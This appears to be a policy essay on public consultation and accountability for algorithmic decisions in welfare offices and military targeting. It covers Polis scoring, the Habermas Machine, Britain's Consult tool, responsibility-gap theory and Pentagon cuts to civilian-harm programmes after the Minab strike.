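An investigation also concentrates on the kind of error that has just happened. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft mistakenly attacked the frigate USS Stark, which had not fired at it, and killed 37 sailors. The Navy then clarified its rules to emphasise that commanders did not have to be shot at before firing. Fogarty listed the Stark attack among the influences on Rogers's decision to fire a year later.

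In 1991 a Patriot battery failed to intercept an Iraqi missile, which killed 28 American soldiers in a barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. Ding writes that running continuously for a long time had made the computer's timing inaccurate. Specialists knew of the fault and had written a patch, but they did not treat it as urgent because they doubted that anyone would run the system that long without restarting it.

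In the 12 years after a missile got through at Dhahran, the Army trained Patriot officers mainly to deal with ballistic missiles. A 2003 Army briefing, described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), found that some of their skills for tracking other aircraft had weakened. Dhahran may not have been the reason, but it gave the Army little cause to practise recognising its own planes.

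## What the public wants and how its views are gathered

Accident investigations begin after harm has occurred, but a government can also ask people in advance which decisions they would leave to a machine, what they expect from the officials working with it, and which errors they fear most. Their answers depend a good deal on how the government asks.

### What people say in ratings and interviews

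In *Balancing Automation and Discretion*, Aljuneidi, Heuten and colleagues (2026) had 43 people use a self-service kiosk that seemed to run on AI, though a researcher controlled it. Everyone did a low-stakes task, renewing an identity card, and a high-stakes one, applying for social housing. The AI decided alone for some participants and under human supervision for others. For the rest, a human decided with the AI's advice. The researchers found no statistically significant effects on the ratings. In interviews, though, participants valued human involvement if it was more than symbolic. They wanted a conversation before the decision to explain their circumstances, and another afterwards if they needed to appeal.

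With about 14 people per arrangement, the study could reliably detect only very large differences in ratings, of roughly a standard deviation or more, so people may still care who decides. The interviews could overstate the wish for human contact, since people may feel they ought to ask for more of it. But their point about dialogue matters regardless of the ratings, because none of the three arrangements guarantees a conversation. In the benefits office, a clerk can approve "recover 180" without ringing the claimant, while a fully automated system could ask her about her wages before issuing anything. Giving the decision back to the clerk would therefore not be enough to ensure the dialogue these participants wanted.

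People also judge a system by who runs it. Yurrita and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 people about algorithms that help enforce public policy, then tested with 223 others whether the decision-maker's profile, the type of model and the source of its data affected how people saw the decision-makers. Only the profile did, so publishing technical details may not help an agency win trust.

People also don't seem to excuse an agency because a machine was involved. *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision* reports a survey experiment with 2,483 people in the Netherlands. Participants held public bodies no less responsible for discrimination by an algorithm than by a human. But they assigned more responsibility when the agency had developed the algorithm itself than when an outside company had, which gives agencies a reason to buy algorithms rather than develop their own.

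### What officers say they would trust

*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. Each officer read nine descriptions of a large war in which the Army uses a new AI technology. The descriptions varied at random in nine respects, including how precise and autonomous the technology was, who regulated it and how many civilians were killed. Officers rated their trust on a five-point scale, which Lushenko converted to run from 0 to 1.

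Officers' average trust was 0.68 when people and the machine shared control and 0.59 when the machine was fully autonomous. Trust was also lower when people operated the technology manually, so it did not simply rise as automation decreased. The highest number of civilian deaths lowered trust by 0.31 compared with the lowest (two or fewer), more than three times the effect of full autonomy. One officer was willing to accept civilian casualties if the technology saved at least as many American soldiers.

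International regulation raised officers' trust in AI by about 0.1 compared with no regulation. Lushenko stresses this result, but trust was almost the same under American regulation (0.66) as under international regulation (0.67). The officers seem to have wanted some oversight without much minding who provided it.

The survey could not really test whether soldiers defer uncritically to machines, though Lushenko reads the results as evidence against that claim. An officer who reads that a system is highly precise and killed 200 civilians has the two facts that matter most, whereas the people who reviewed the target in Minab had to discover that their information was wrong. Lushenko acknowledges that the survey did not reproduce the anxiety and lack of sleep of a real crisis. It also described technology used by forces in the field, so the results are less relevant to the article's subject,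 advice to leaders in a war room.

*Officers' Perceptions on Cyberwarfare Enhanced with Artificial Intelligence* describes surveys from 2023 and 2025 in which Finnish officers gave similar answers. The officers, students on the General Staff Officer Course, strongly supported AI for demanding military tasks if a human stayed on the loop, a weaker condition than requiring a human to approve each action.

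Officers' stated trust in a system may also be a poor guide to whether they will use it. Lushenko (2023) warns in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* that officers can approve tools they do not trust. An officer might do so because a superior has already bought the system or because the enemy has one. But the West Point cadets acted much as the war-college officers said they would, changing their answers more often when the adviser was described as extensively tested. An army could directly compare what officers say with what they do by asking them what error rate they would tolerate, then seeing who stops using a system that exceeds it.

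### Asking before a system starts work

Survey answers influence a system only if someone acts on them. Some governments have therefore asked the public for its views while designers could still change the system.

Allegheny County held community meetings before it launched its child-protection tool in 2016. It also commissioned and published an ethical review by Tim Dare, a philosopher, and Eileen Gambrill, a scholar of social work. They judged the tool ethically appropriate and argued that the county did not need families' consent to score them. They also discussed the risk that investigators who knew a family's score would find what the score led them to expect. The county does not show investigators the score, and it left race out of the model.

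By the time of the meetings, the county had already invited bids for a predictive tool and picked a research team, so residents could more easily shape the tool than stop it. Other important choices looked too technical for a public meeting. In *The Devil is in the Details* (2023), Marissa Gerchick and colleagues at the American Civil Liberties Union and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group argued that the designers had in effect made policy when they chose which records to count and how to group the scores. For example, old contacts with public services could keep raising a family's score, and the family could do nothing about it. Residents don't need statistics to judge how long a mother's old mental-health record should count against her, if someone asks them plainly.

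Canada includes consultation in the questionnaire that sets a federal system's impact level. The algorithmic impact assessment has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, including some about whom the department has consulted. The risk answers produce a percentage score, and each quarter of the scale corresponds to one of the four levels. A department that earns at least 80 per cent of the mitigation points can take 15 per cent off its risk score.

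Suppose a benefits system scores 56 per cent. That puts it at level three, where a human must make the final decision. The 15 per cent deduction lowers its score to 47.6 per cent, which puts it at level two, where the system may decide alone. Consulting people can therefore help a department qualify for a level that requires less human involvement, even if it changes nothing in response. Departments must publish the completed assessment, so outsiders can at least dispute the answers in it.

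A Dutch experiment brought outsiders in later, through a city's public register of algorithms. De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026), in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, studied the entry for Avola, a tool that applies coded welfare rules and advises caseworkers on who is eligible. The eight participants were four city employees, two people from the municipal ombudsman's office and two from civil-society organisations. Six joined three-hour workshops, where they added to a large map of the system whatever the register had left out.

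The civil-society participants asked who had taken part in the risk assessments and whether the assessments still applied to the current version. One pointed out that the register stressed the caseworker's final say but could not show the conditions in which caseworkers decide. For instance, they might have too little time to disagree with Avola and have to justify every departure from it. An ombudsman employee noted that the meeting between citizen and caseworker was "the only human connection" on the map.

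The researchers used the maps to work out how the system might fail. In one scenario, a government database holds an out-of-date record, the caseworker trusts Avola because it "implements the law", and an eligible person gets nothing. The person complains, but staff treat each complaint separately and nobody notices the pattern. The register offered no evidence against this, since it recorded only that the city had carried out a fundamental-rights assessment. When the researchers obtained the assessment, they found that the city kept no error figures, because errors were "so marginal that no number can be attached to it".

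The exercise clearly found risks that the register did not reveal, although it did not show how likely they were. The participants changed the researchers' list of hazards, but De Troya and colleagues report no resulting change to Avola. No benefit claimants took part. The researchers deliberately chose intermediaries instead, because people who suffer harm often need expert help to make their case. Still, a claimant might have known at once which letters people don't understand.

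### How Polis finds agreement

Officials face the same difficulty with any policy on which thousands of people have views, because they cannot hold a workshop with all of them. Polis, an open-source program first developed in Seattle, collects opinions without letting participants argue with one another.

An organiser sets a topic and usually adds a few opening statements. Participants vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on one short statement at a time, and can add their own. Nobody can reply to a statement, so someone who dislikes it has to vote against it or write an alternative.

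The program stores the votes in a grid with a row for each person and a column for each statement. It then reduces the grid to a two-dimensional map that places people who voted alike close together, and sorts people who are near each other on the map into groups. Nobody has to declare a party or an identity, because the groups come from the votes.

Polis ranks statements by agreement across groups, which it calculates by multiplying together the share of each group that agrees. Suppose a council asks about benefit debts and the voters fall into two groups, A with 900 people and B with 100.

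| Statement | Group A agrees | Group B agrees | Product | All voters who agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone claimants before demanding money | 80% | 60% | 0.48 | 78% |
| Recover every debt within a year | 95% | 30% | 0.285 | 88.5% |

Polis ranks the phone call above fast recovery, whereas a simple count of votes would put fast recovery first. Polis multiplies the groups' shares of agreement, which gives 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 for the phone call and 0.95 × 0.3 = 0.285 for fast recovery. Low support in any group lowers the product, so a large group can't put a statement first by size alone. Polis also adjusts each share so that a few early votes don't count for too much. It adds one to the number who agree and two to the number of votes, so a statement with three votes, all in favour, gets 4/5, or 0.8, instead of 1.

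The score measures only breadth of support. "Letters should be easy to read" would probably score higher than both statements in the table, although agreement on it would settle nothing about debt. The product also shrinks as the number of groups grows. Agreement of 80 per cent in every group gives 0.64 with two groups and about 0.41 with four, so there is little value in comparing scores from different consultations. The groups depend on which statements people voted on, so an organiser who picks the opening statements has some influence over where the divisions appear.

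### vTaiwan and Bowling Green

The best-known use of Polis is vTaiwan, which the government and volunteers from Taiwan's civic-technology community set up after students occupied the parliament in 2014. In 2015 it took up the dispute over Uber. Participants split into supporters and opponents of the company, but agreed on matters such as insurance for passengers. Officials then discussed the results with Uber and taxi drivers in a public meeting. The next year, the government introduced rules that let licensed taxis work through apps.

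By August 2018 vTaiwan had dealt with 26 issues, and its organisers said that more than 80 per cent had led to decisive government action. The organisers themselves judged what counted as decisive, and nobody has compared the figure with how often the government acted on similar issues without vTaiwan. Many of the issues concerned the digital economy, where the people affected were often online already. The government did not have to follow the results, and a legislator who had helped start the project complained about this to MIT Technology Review in 2018. Officials used vTaiwan less in later years.

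A larger American trial took place in Bowling Green, Kentucky, in early 2025, as part of planning for the next 25 years. Nearly 8,000 residents cast more than a million votes on about 4,000 ideas, and an AI tool from Jigsaw, a Google unit, summarised the results. At least 80 per cent of voters agreed on some 2,370 of the ideas. Agreement on that scale is encouraging in a divided country, but officials still have to choose among those ideas, because a county can't pay for them all. Residents could vote for one idea without giving up another, so the results don't show which ones they would sacrifice to have the others.

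### The Habermas Machine

Language models can rank existing statements and also draft a position. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, tested a system they named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Their experiments involved 5,734 people in Britain.

Each member of a small group first wrote an opinion on a political question. A language model drafted several statements meant to express the group's shared view. A second model predicted how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule used those predictions to pick a winner. Members then criticised the winning draft, and the system repeated the process to produce a revised statement.

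Participants preferred the machine's statements to a human mediator's 56 per cent of the time, and rated them clearer, more informative and less biased. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points over the discussion. The main results also held in a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to reflect the British population. An analysis of the wording suggested that successful revisions included dissenting views without losing the majority.

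The human mediators were other participants with a financial reward for writing well, so the result does not show that the machine beats a professional mediator. However, the model dates from 2022, and today's models would very likely write better statements. The system also did not check facts, which is a more lasting limit. If five people all believe that most benefit debts come from fraud, a fair summary of their common ground will contain that error. Participants never spoke to each other, either. Someone who changes their mind after hearing a neighbour describe losing a flat may have learned something that a well-written paragraph would not have taught them.

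### Letting AI read the responses

Most governments still consult people by publishing questions and inviting written answers. Britain's Incubator for AI, a team inside government, built a tool called Consult to sort these answers. It generates a list of themes, officials edit the list, and the tool then assigns each answer to one or more themes.

The tool's first live test, in 2025, was a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers, with more than 2,000 responses. Officials also reviewed every response by hand. The tool's F1 score, which combines the share of its labels that were right with the share of the right labels that it found, was 0.76. If the reviewers and the tool had each applied 1,000 labels, 760 would have matched, 240 of the tool's labels would have been wrong, and it would have missed 240 of the reviewers' labels. The errors hardly changed which themes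 were most common, so the results were good enough to chart popular concerns, but they were much less adequate for people whose objections were put under the wrong heading.

Later in 2025 the government used Consult to sort more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry. The sorting took about two hours and cost £240, and experts then spent 22 hours checking it. The government reported that the tool's results matched those of human experts 83 per cent of the time, while two groups of experts matched each other only 55 per cent of the time. Sorting by officials is therefore an imperfect benchmark, and the tool may well be more consistent than they are. But 22 hours allows only about 1.6 seconds for each response, so the experts cannot have reread them all.

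Checks of this kind mainly test whether the labels are correct, but a correct label can still omit important details. Suppose a council proposes to recover debts automatically unless the claimant objects within ten days. Of 2,000 responses, 300 ask for more time. One of these, from a night shelter, explains that the shelter holds residents' post for a week. "Wants a longer deadline" is an accurate label, but an official who reads only that would not learn that nearly everyone in the shelter would miss the deadline. As with AI summaries of case files, officials would have to read some of the originals in full, starting with those that describe a specific failure.

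British courts expect public bodies to consult while a proposal can still change, and to consider the responses conscientiously. American agencies must respond to significant comments on a proposed rule. Neither duty obliges officials to do what most people ask. One well-founded comment can require an answer, while 10,000 copies of a form letter may need only a single response. A tool that ranks themes by frequency is therefore less useful for a consultation than it would be for a vote, because the number of people making a point matters less.

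Counts of public comments are also easy to corrupt. When the US Federal Communications Commission consulted on internet rules in 2017, it received more than 22 million comments. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. Language models have since made it much easier to write fakes that don't look alike.

Even honest responses come from people with the time and confidence to write. A claimant who missed a questionnaire because it went to an online account she no longer used, as happened to some in Michigan, will probably miss the consultation too. Random selection, as in the British citizens' assembly, reaches such people better than any software, particularly if the organisers pay them to attend. But it costs more per person than an online form, so it suits a few important questions, such as how many missed overpayments are as bad as one false accusation.

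### Why defence has few such channels

American law exempts military functions from the usual duty to publish proposed rules and invite comments. Armed forces have reason to keep some things secret, because an enemy who knew how a system picks targets could hide from it. The people with the most at stake, such as families in Minab, also have no say in the process. They could not have answered a Pentagon consultation, and American politicians do not need their votes.

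The public can discuss general values despite secrecy. In 2019 the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers, held public listening sessions and took written comments on ethical principles for military AI. The Pentagon adopted the principles in 2020. The sessions gave the public a chance to influence broad terms such as "traceable" and "governable", but no say over any particular system or over how many civilian deaths a commander may accept.

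Legislators are the main substitute for asking the public directly. In April 2026 Hegseth told a Senate committee, "We follow the law and humans make decisions." *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas, 2026) points out that the law sets no explicit limits on where in the kill chain commanders may use AI, so his answer was compatible with almost any arrangement short of a machine that fires by itself. In September, witnesses told members of Congress at a hearing of the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission that human approval might not be enough to ensure human control, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). The commission can publicise a problem but cannot send a bill to the House.

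Letters from legislators can contain better, more precise questions than a public consultation usually would. After the Minab strike, more than 120 House Democrats asked Hegseth whether Maven had identified the school as a target and, if so, whether a human had verified it. They also asked about AI's role in selecting targets, assessing intelligence and making legal determinations, and at what point a human reviewed its work. *Question for Hegseth* (Common Dreams, 2026) quotes the questions. Six months later, the Pentagon had still not published its investigation.

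In another letter, ten Democrats led by Senator Elizabeth Warren asked 20 questions about cuts to the military's work on protecting civilians and set a deadline of 9 July. They wanted to know current staffing and funding, and why the Pentagon had not cooperated with its own inspector general. According to Salon's *Hegseth “defunded, impeded” efforts to protect civilians, lawmakers say* (2026), the Pentagon told reporters only that it would reply to the legislators directly. The public may therefore not learn the answers.

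This channel is potentially stronger than a consultation because legislators can see classified material that citizens cannot, and Congress controls the military's budget. A committee with a willing majority can compel witnesses and documents or withhold money, but the Democrats who wrote these letters were in the minority and could only make requests.

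## Who answers for a decision

In 2007 Mark Bovens described accountability as a relationship in which one side must explain and justify what it did, and the other can question it, judge the answer and impose consequences. A benefits office, for example, must explain a debt to a tribunal that can cancel it, and a minister must explain decisions to a parliament. The legislators who wrote to Hegseth about Minab could ask him questions but could not make him answer.

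A person can be accountable for a decision without deserving blame. A minister may have to explain a harmful decision that any reasonable person would have made. Much of the philosophical debate is about whether anyone deserves blame when a machine goes wrong.

### The responsibility gap

People have traditionally held a machine's maker or operator responsible for what it does. Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argued that this practice fails for learning machines, because their makers and operators cannot, even in principle, predict what the machines will do. Matthias thought it unrealistic to stop using them, which leaves society with harms that it cannot fairly blame on anyone.

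In 2007 the philosopher Robert Sparrow applied similar reasoning to weapons that choose their own targets. Sparrow argued that if one of them committed a war crime, it would be unfair to blame the programmer or the commander, who could not control its choice, and pointless to blame the machine, which cannot suffer punishment. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons is unethical, because a just war requires that someone can answer for the deaths in it.

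This argument fits few of the systems that governments have used so far. Anyone who read Robodebt's rule could predict what it would do. People may be unable to predict which cases a learning system will get wrong, but testers can measure how often it is wrong. If they find that one recommendation in 100 is a false accusation, an office that acts on 10,000 recommendations has chosen to accuse about 100 people falsely, even though it cannot name them in advance. If nobody tested the system, whoever approved it chose to put other people's money at an unknown risk.

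A gap in responsibility remains when a system causes harm that careful testing gave no reason to expect. The same thing happens with bridges and medicines, and the people harmed can still expect an explanation and compensation even when nobody deserves punishment.

### The moral crumple zone

The opposite danger is that people blame someone too quickly and choose the wrong person. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the operator of an automated system to the part of a car that buckles in a crash to protect the driver. The operator can end up protecting the technology by taking the blame for a failure that he or she had little power to prevent.

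One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks newspapers were blaming human error. But the control room had no direct gauge for the water level in the reactor core, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. Managers had also ignored repeated trouble with the filters that set off the accident.

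Elish contrasts this with the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The press blamed the computer. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, and by then investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. The technicians could not have seen it. Operators therefore seem most likely to be blamed in the first days after a well-publicised disaster, before anyone has examined the design.

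These are selected cases, so they cannot show how often operators are blamed unfairly. Operators are also sometimes at fault. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its software had misclassified her, and the car's built-in automatic braking did not work while Uber's software was driving. The safety driver may have been looking at a phone. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and in 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment. The driver was responsible for watching the road, but people are bad at supervising a car that drives itself, and Uber had designed the job to depend on it.

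Sometimes the blame does move up the hierarchy. Robodebt's Royal Commission criticised senior officials and ministers, not the clerks who answered the telephones.

### How people divide blame

Experiments give Elish's idea partial support. In a 2020 study, Edmond Awad and colleagues asked people to assign blame for imaginary crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian while a human and a machine shared control. When only one of them had made a mistake, people put more blame on whichever it was, but when both had, they blamed the human more. A clerk who approves a wrong recommendation is in much the same position as the driver in that last case.

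A chain of command may change how people assign blame. In 2019 Bertram Malle, Stuti Thapa Magar and Matthias Scheutz published three surveys about a decision to bomb a terrorist compound at the risk of killing a child. The decision-maker was a human pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI system. Only 72 per cent of participants were comfortable making moral judgments about the AI, and 51 per cent about the drone. Among those who were, more than 80 per cent thought the strike should go ahead, and people held the same view about the pilot. But participants blamed pilots and machines differently, apparently because they saw the pilot as part of a military hierarchy that could justify the act.

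The Dutch survey experiment on discrimination suggests that institutions do not escape blame by using software. But none of these studies asked people to divide the blame for one wrong decision among a clerk, an agency and a software company, as the public has to after a benefits scandal.

### Meaningful human control

Designers could try to prevent both problems by keeping the right people in control from the start. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) propose two conditions that any such system must meet.

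The first condition, which they call tracking, is that the system must respond to the facts and the human moral reasons that matter in a situation, and behave differently when those change. Their example of a failure is an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but had learned to look for snow in the background, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. In the benefits office, a system fails this condition if it would print "recover 180" whether or not a payslip showed that the wages were late.

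The second condition, tracing, requires that at least one person among the system's designers and users understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may rightly hold him or her responsible for them. The person need not be present when the harm occurs. A drunk driver may be unable to steer by the time of the crash, but is responsible for having decided to drink. A manager who gives a clerk 200 recommendations a day can likewise be responsible for errors that the clerk had no time to catch.

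The theory is less helpful when a system does exactly what its owners want. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system under meaningful human control can serve bad ends, and that people may disagree about whose reasons it should track. Robodebt tracked the government's wish to save money very well, but did not track the law's reason for counting income by the fortnight. The theory provides no way to choose between those reasons, so a legislature or a court has to.

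Villar, in *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line*, sets a similar standard for targeting software. Officers can still assess whether a target is lawful if a system only displays the information that forces have gathered. But a system that generates a target profile has already selected the facts that count, and Villar argues that approving the profile is not a legal assessment. That goes too far if the officer can open the underlying images and has time to study them, but it is fair when the officer reads only the profile.

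### Responsibility for choosing the system

Some lawyers think the chain of command already solves the problem. Mark Roorda, whose argument Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss, holds that commanders keep enough control over an autonomous weapon if they follow a proper targeting procedure, such as NATO's, before they deploy it. If they send it somewhere unsuitable, the fault lies in the decision to deploy it there. American diplomats also rely on human responsibility. At the Geneva talks in March 2026, they resisted fixed thresholds for human control, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026).

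Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reply that commanders may be unable to understand a weapon even when a procedure requires them to. Before deploying one, a general would have to judge how accurate it is, whether it can comply with the law in that place, whether the enemy could tamper with its software, and how well trained its operators are. Commanders who depend heavily on computers may also feel less responsible for the results.

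A commander who does not understand a weapon may well not be in control of it, but is still answerable for the decision to deploy it. Similarly, a minister does not need to read the code of a benefits system, but can ask for its error rate, the legal advice and the number of cases each clerk must handle. A minister who did not know these things has a better defence if officials hid them, as they did with Robodebt.

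Written warnings make this kind of responsibility easier to trace. In early 2025 Hegseth asked commanders to choose among three ways of cutting the Pentagon's programme for protecting civilians. Nine chose the mildest, a 65 per cent cut in staff, and two rejected all three, according to ProPublica's *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* (2026). Central Command warned in a memo that cuts would increase the risk of misidentifying targets. Hegseth then left only a handful of people in the programme. Nobody has proved that the cuts caused the strike in Minab, but the memo makes it hard for the Pentagon to claim that it could not have foreseen the risk.

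### The vendor, the data's owner and the user

A system may combine one company's software, another body's data and a third body's staff, and each can blame the others for a failure. In September 2026 three senior Democratic senators asked the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to give their inspectors general unrestricted access to investigate two reported failures, according to Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*. One was the outdated data behind the Minab strike. The other was an operation that forces aborted after AI had apparently put false information into an intelligence report.

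If both reports are accurate, the first question in the Minab case is why the owner of the database did not keep it up to date. In the other case, the vendor should explain why its model invented something, and the staff should explain why they passed it on.

It makes sense for each party to answer for what it is best placed to check. The vendor can test the software in realistic conditions and tell customers what it does not check. The data's owner can keep records accurate and dated. The user decides whether to rely on the system and how much time reviewers get. Mistakes can still be missed when the parties have different ideas about who checks for them. For example, some of Central Command's staff expected Maven to flag old intelligence, but Palantir did not consider that its job. A contract could prevent this with little extra work by naming who checks the age of each record.

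A bipartisan House bill introduced in July would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a source that does not use AI, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). This would help catch the model's errors, but not necessarily errors in the data. The old database entry for the Minab school may well have counted as such a source, so the source would also have to be recent and independent.

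In practice, most of the burden falls on the user. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) note that vendors of AI agents, programs that carry out many steps by themselves, tell users to double-check results but give them few means of doing so. They also note that people who must approve one prompt after another stop paying attention. They want developers to build in pauses that make users think, and employers to rotate staff and maintain their skills.

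The law gives vendors limited reason to take on more responsibility. The EU has withdrawn a proposed directive on liability for AI, which critics said would have excluded systems in which a human played a role. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) points out that this exclusion would have rewarded companies for describing a product as having a "human in the loop", whatever the human did. In the United States, a 1988 Supreme Court ruling protects military contractors from many lawsuits over faulty designs if the government approved reasonably precise specifications and the contractor disclosed the dangers it knew about.

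### Ways of making someone answer

According to Oliverio, Anna Mysyshyn of the Institute for Innovative Governance testified at the September 2026 hearing on military AI that an approval button does not prove human control. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses from advocacy groups, research institutes and a university. None represented the Pentagon or a company that sells military AI software.

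A record of what the system displayed, when, and what the person opened before deciding would be better evidence of control. If a log shows that a clerk approved a recommendation eight seconds after it appeared and that nobody opened the payslip, there was no real review. Aegis's recordings were similarly valuable because they contradicted what the crew of the Vincennes remembered. But a log cannot show what someone was thinking, and a clerk who leaves a file open without reading it will appear to have reviewed it. The log also will not show who set the system's threshold unless the office records that decision too.

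Written reasons can reveal that a clerk misunderstood the rule or never considered the claimant's explanation. If an office requires reasons only when clerks override the system's recommendation, accepting it becomes the easier choice, so the office should also require reasons in a random sample of cases where clerks accept it. Clerks may still paste in a standard phrase or invent a justification afterwards, and a language model can write a convincing one in seconds.

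An appeal brings in facts that only the affected person has, but it works only if the reviewer has the power to reverse the decision, and it does not help people who never appeal. If an office sends 5,000 wrong demands, 5 per cent of the recipients appeal and nine in ten of them win, the office cancels 225 debts and leaves 4,775 in place. The 90 per cent success rate should still alarm the office, if someone there tracks the results of appeals. Appeals also miss errors that nobody has a reason to contest, such as a low risk score for a child who is in danger.

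An independent auditor can examine cases at random, including cases nobody complained about. Joe Chapa of the University of Massachusetts Boston also raised the auditing of past decisions at the hearing. An audit's findings depend on the standard it applies. Auditors who checked only whether Michigan's examiners followed agency policy would have approved the averaged wages, because averaging was the policy.

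Investigators can trace a failure across organisations, but they start only after harm has occurred and someone has recognised it as harm. The Pentagon has acknowledged that its operations killed 153 civilians in 2025, but that count excludes everyone killed in its strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026). A death that the military does not count as civilian is unlikely to lead to an inquiry into civilian harm.

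### The inspector general's review

A 2022 Pentagon plan to reduce civilian harm could have supplied several of these safeguards. It set 11 objectives and 133 actions, including a shared database of incidents. In a May 2026 audit, the DoD Inspector General (2026) reported that the department had mostly completed seven objectives and partly completed four by February 2025. It had fully met none by the plan's deadline at the end of September 2025.

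Some of the problems began under the previous administration. The steering committee took more than two years, until December 2024, to say which offices were responsible for each action, and some entries named only "combatant commands". It also tracked progress through the offices' reports on their own work, in a system whose data one Pentagon official called incomplete and inaccurate.

In February 2025 two senior officials proposed abolishing or greatly reducing the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which advises commands on avoiding civilian harm. By April 2026 Hegseth had announced no decision, but the Army had stopped paying for the database, the committee had stopped meeting and many of the staff had left. Federal law still requires both the centre and a policy on civilian casualties, but it is hard to hold anyone to account for a decision that nobody formally made. Army Secretary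 Dan Driscoll told a House committee that some of the disruption came from reorganisation, according to Military Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* (2026).

The inspector general recommended a plan to make sure that the department obeys the law. Inspectors general can repeat their recommendations but cannot order a department to follow them. The under secretary for policy did not agree that the department needed a plan, and the recommendation remained unresolved.

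There are also doubts about the office's independence. President Trump dismissed the previous inspector general, and Just Security reports concern about the successor's earlier ties to the administration. A former head of harm assessments at the centre called the review a "whitewash", according to The Intercept (2026). If the office was biased, it probably favoured the Pentagon, which makes its criticisms more credible. Around the time the review came out, the commander of the war in Iran said that the United States had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on schools and hospitals. The abandoned database might have helped to check those reports.

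### A claimant and a strike victim

| | Benefit claimant | Survivor of an American strike |
|---|---|---|
| Learns of the decision | From a letter | From the attack, perhaps without knowing who ordered it or why |
| Sees the evidence | Usually, at least on appeal | Rarely, because the records are secret |
| Gets the decision reversed | Possibly, by a tribunal | Never |
| Receives money | A refund, if the appeal succeeds | A payment, if the military chooses to make one |
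| Can look to other investigators | Ombudsmen, auditors and courts | Inspectors general, legislators and UN missions |

American law lets people sue the federal government for negligence but excludes claims that arise from combat in wartime. Congress has required the Pentagon to give survivors and the rest of the public a way to report deaths. But when Airwars tried to send evidence of casualties to Southern Command, which directs the strikes on boats, it learned that the command had no infrastructure for such reports, according to Truthout's *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI*.

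Armed forces have some means of accountability that a welfare office lacks. They record much of what their systems display, and they can quickly remove a commander or court-martial a soldier. But officers answer mainly to their superiors, who may have chosen the system and set the pace of the strikes.

Nobody can reverse a strike, so the closest thing to an appeal is a check beforehand by a staff member whose job is to ask whether the building is really a military headquarters or a school. More than 150 people once worked on protecting civilians in this way. About two dozen remained in August 2026, when a proposal to restore the number to about 70 was awaiting Hegseth's approval, according to *Pentagon explores partially restoring civilian protection program* (Fadel and Bowman, 2026).

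*Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) reports that the Pentagon has developed an AI assistant to speed up the work. Truthout adds that service members also use Maven to assess the civilians around a target. If Maven helps propose a target and then check who lives nearby, one outdated record could mislead the staff at both steps.
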